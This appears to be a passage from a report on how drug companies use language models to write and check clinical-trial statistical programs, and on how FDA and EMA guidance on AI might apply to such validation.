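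At GSK, the production programmer gives a language model the specification and a standard prompt, then tests and corrects the R code it returns. Ehmann and Offenbecker write in *Utilizing AI for Automated Conversion of ADaM™ Specifications to R Code* that this programmer is the single owner of the result. A separate validating programmer must not reuse the draft, the code or the prompt and response history before doing the check.

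These rules protect independence well, except that the validating programmer may use the same code-generating system as the production programmer, as long as they keep away from the production programmer's files. Both people could then start from drafts that the same model wrote from the same specification and standard prompt. Two named people would nominally have written separate programs, but the programs would resemble those of two instances of one model and would be only as independent as the two people's corrections made them.

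Ehmann and Offenbecker put most of the human effort into the specification. They advise authors to write "last non-missing value prior to Day 1" instead of "baseline" when that is what they mean. In the blood pressure example, this wording would have led both programmers to use the reading of 150, even if that was not the protocol's baseline. Somebody therefore has to check these precise rules before either model receives them.

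Their paper reports faster dataset preparation and promises measures of speed and code quality, but it contains no figures. It does report that the models struggled with derived records, such as averages of several readings.

### Tools that review, and tools without results

Several other projects use AI to check trial data or programs without writing a second program. In November 2025, SAS and the testing company SGS announced an agent that will review code against the statistical analysis plan, find mistakes and correct them. The companies predicted lower costs and less manual review, but their announcement includes no test results. An agent that corrects the production program doesn't produce a second set of results to compare. If it misapplies the plan, it could replace a correct calculation with a wrong one, so its corrections would need a separate check.

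*AI-Augmented SDTM Review* (Patel, 2026) describes using language models to help people review the standard datasets that hold a trial's collected data. It was presented at PharmaSUG, a conference for drug-industry programmers. *Friction to Flow* (Attri and Becker, 2026) covers production instead, presenting a SAS Institute system that converts raw data into standard datasets and final tables and records which data each result came from. This record would make errors easier to trace, but it comes from the same system as the results.

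Maripally takes a more conservative position in *From Automation to Audit-Readiness*, an overview for PHUSE, arguing that language models should be "first-draft assistants" and that the most important safety and efficacy results should still have full independent programming. Maripally also notes that a model may write different code each time it receives the same request. This is inconvenient but manageable for a validating programmer, because the team can freeze the program it used and rerun it.

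Of the companies running these projects, only Merck and Johnson & Johnson published measurements. Merck mainly measured agreement with a reference, while Johnson & Johnson mainly measured drafting speed. Neither company reported how many real errors its pairing caught or missed.

### What the FDA and EMA have said

The FDA draft covers AI that produces information to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes uses that only make a company's internal work more efficient, if they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. Neither the scope nor the list of typical uses mentions AI that writes or checks statistical programs.

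It is unclear whether the draft's exclusion for internal workflows covers an AI validating programmer. A company might think it does, because the AI's numbers do not go into the report. But the company relies on the AI to find errors in the reported numbers, and a poor check makes the results less reliable, so it would be unsafe to assume that the exclusion applies. The draft encourages companies to ask the agency early if they are unsure.

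The draft's method for assessing risk is useful here, although its examples come from other areas. Risk depends on how much the AI system contributes to an answer compared with other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be. In one example, an AI system inspects the fill level of every vial of a drug, and the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. A wrong volume could cause medication errors, but the separate measurements reduce the risk rating from high to medium. The risk is high in another example, where an AI system alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose that might cause a life-threatening reaction.

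By the same reasoning, an AI-written program for a trial's primary outcome would carry less risk if a person independently wrote the second program than if another instance of the same model did. This extends the FDA's reasoning to double programming, which the agency itself has not done.

In January 2026 the European and American agencies jointly issued ten principles, which the EMA published as *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). They cover AI that generates or analyses evidence, which is broad enough to include statistical programming, but they do not mention a second programmer. One principle calls for checks in proportion to the risk, and another calls for traceable records of analytical decisions.

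The principle most relevant to these pairings is that companies should assess the complete system, including how people and AI interact, so a match rate for the model alone would not be enough. A company that relies on a person to approve derivation plans should also measure how often that person notices a wrong one. Merck's test included a human reviewer but did not measure this.

Yan and Zhang call their controls "arguably more thorough than traditional QC", partly because their system logs every input, output and version. These logs would help an inspector reconstruct what happened, but they are not evidence that the system catches more errors than a human programmer does.

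The FDA may issue more specific guidance. *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the web page of the agency's drug centre, lists the 2025 document as a draft, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* also described it as unfinished in 2026. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that in July 2026 the drug centre added a supplement to the list of guidance it planned to issue that year, on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. The supplement could cover AI-written validating programs, but the list does not bind the agency. Later that month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

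The PHUSE working group has reviewed the 2025 draft and welcomes its structure. In the second phase of its project, the group plans to consider whether regulation will hinder the use of AI for quality control.
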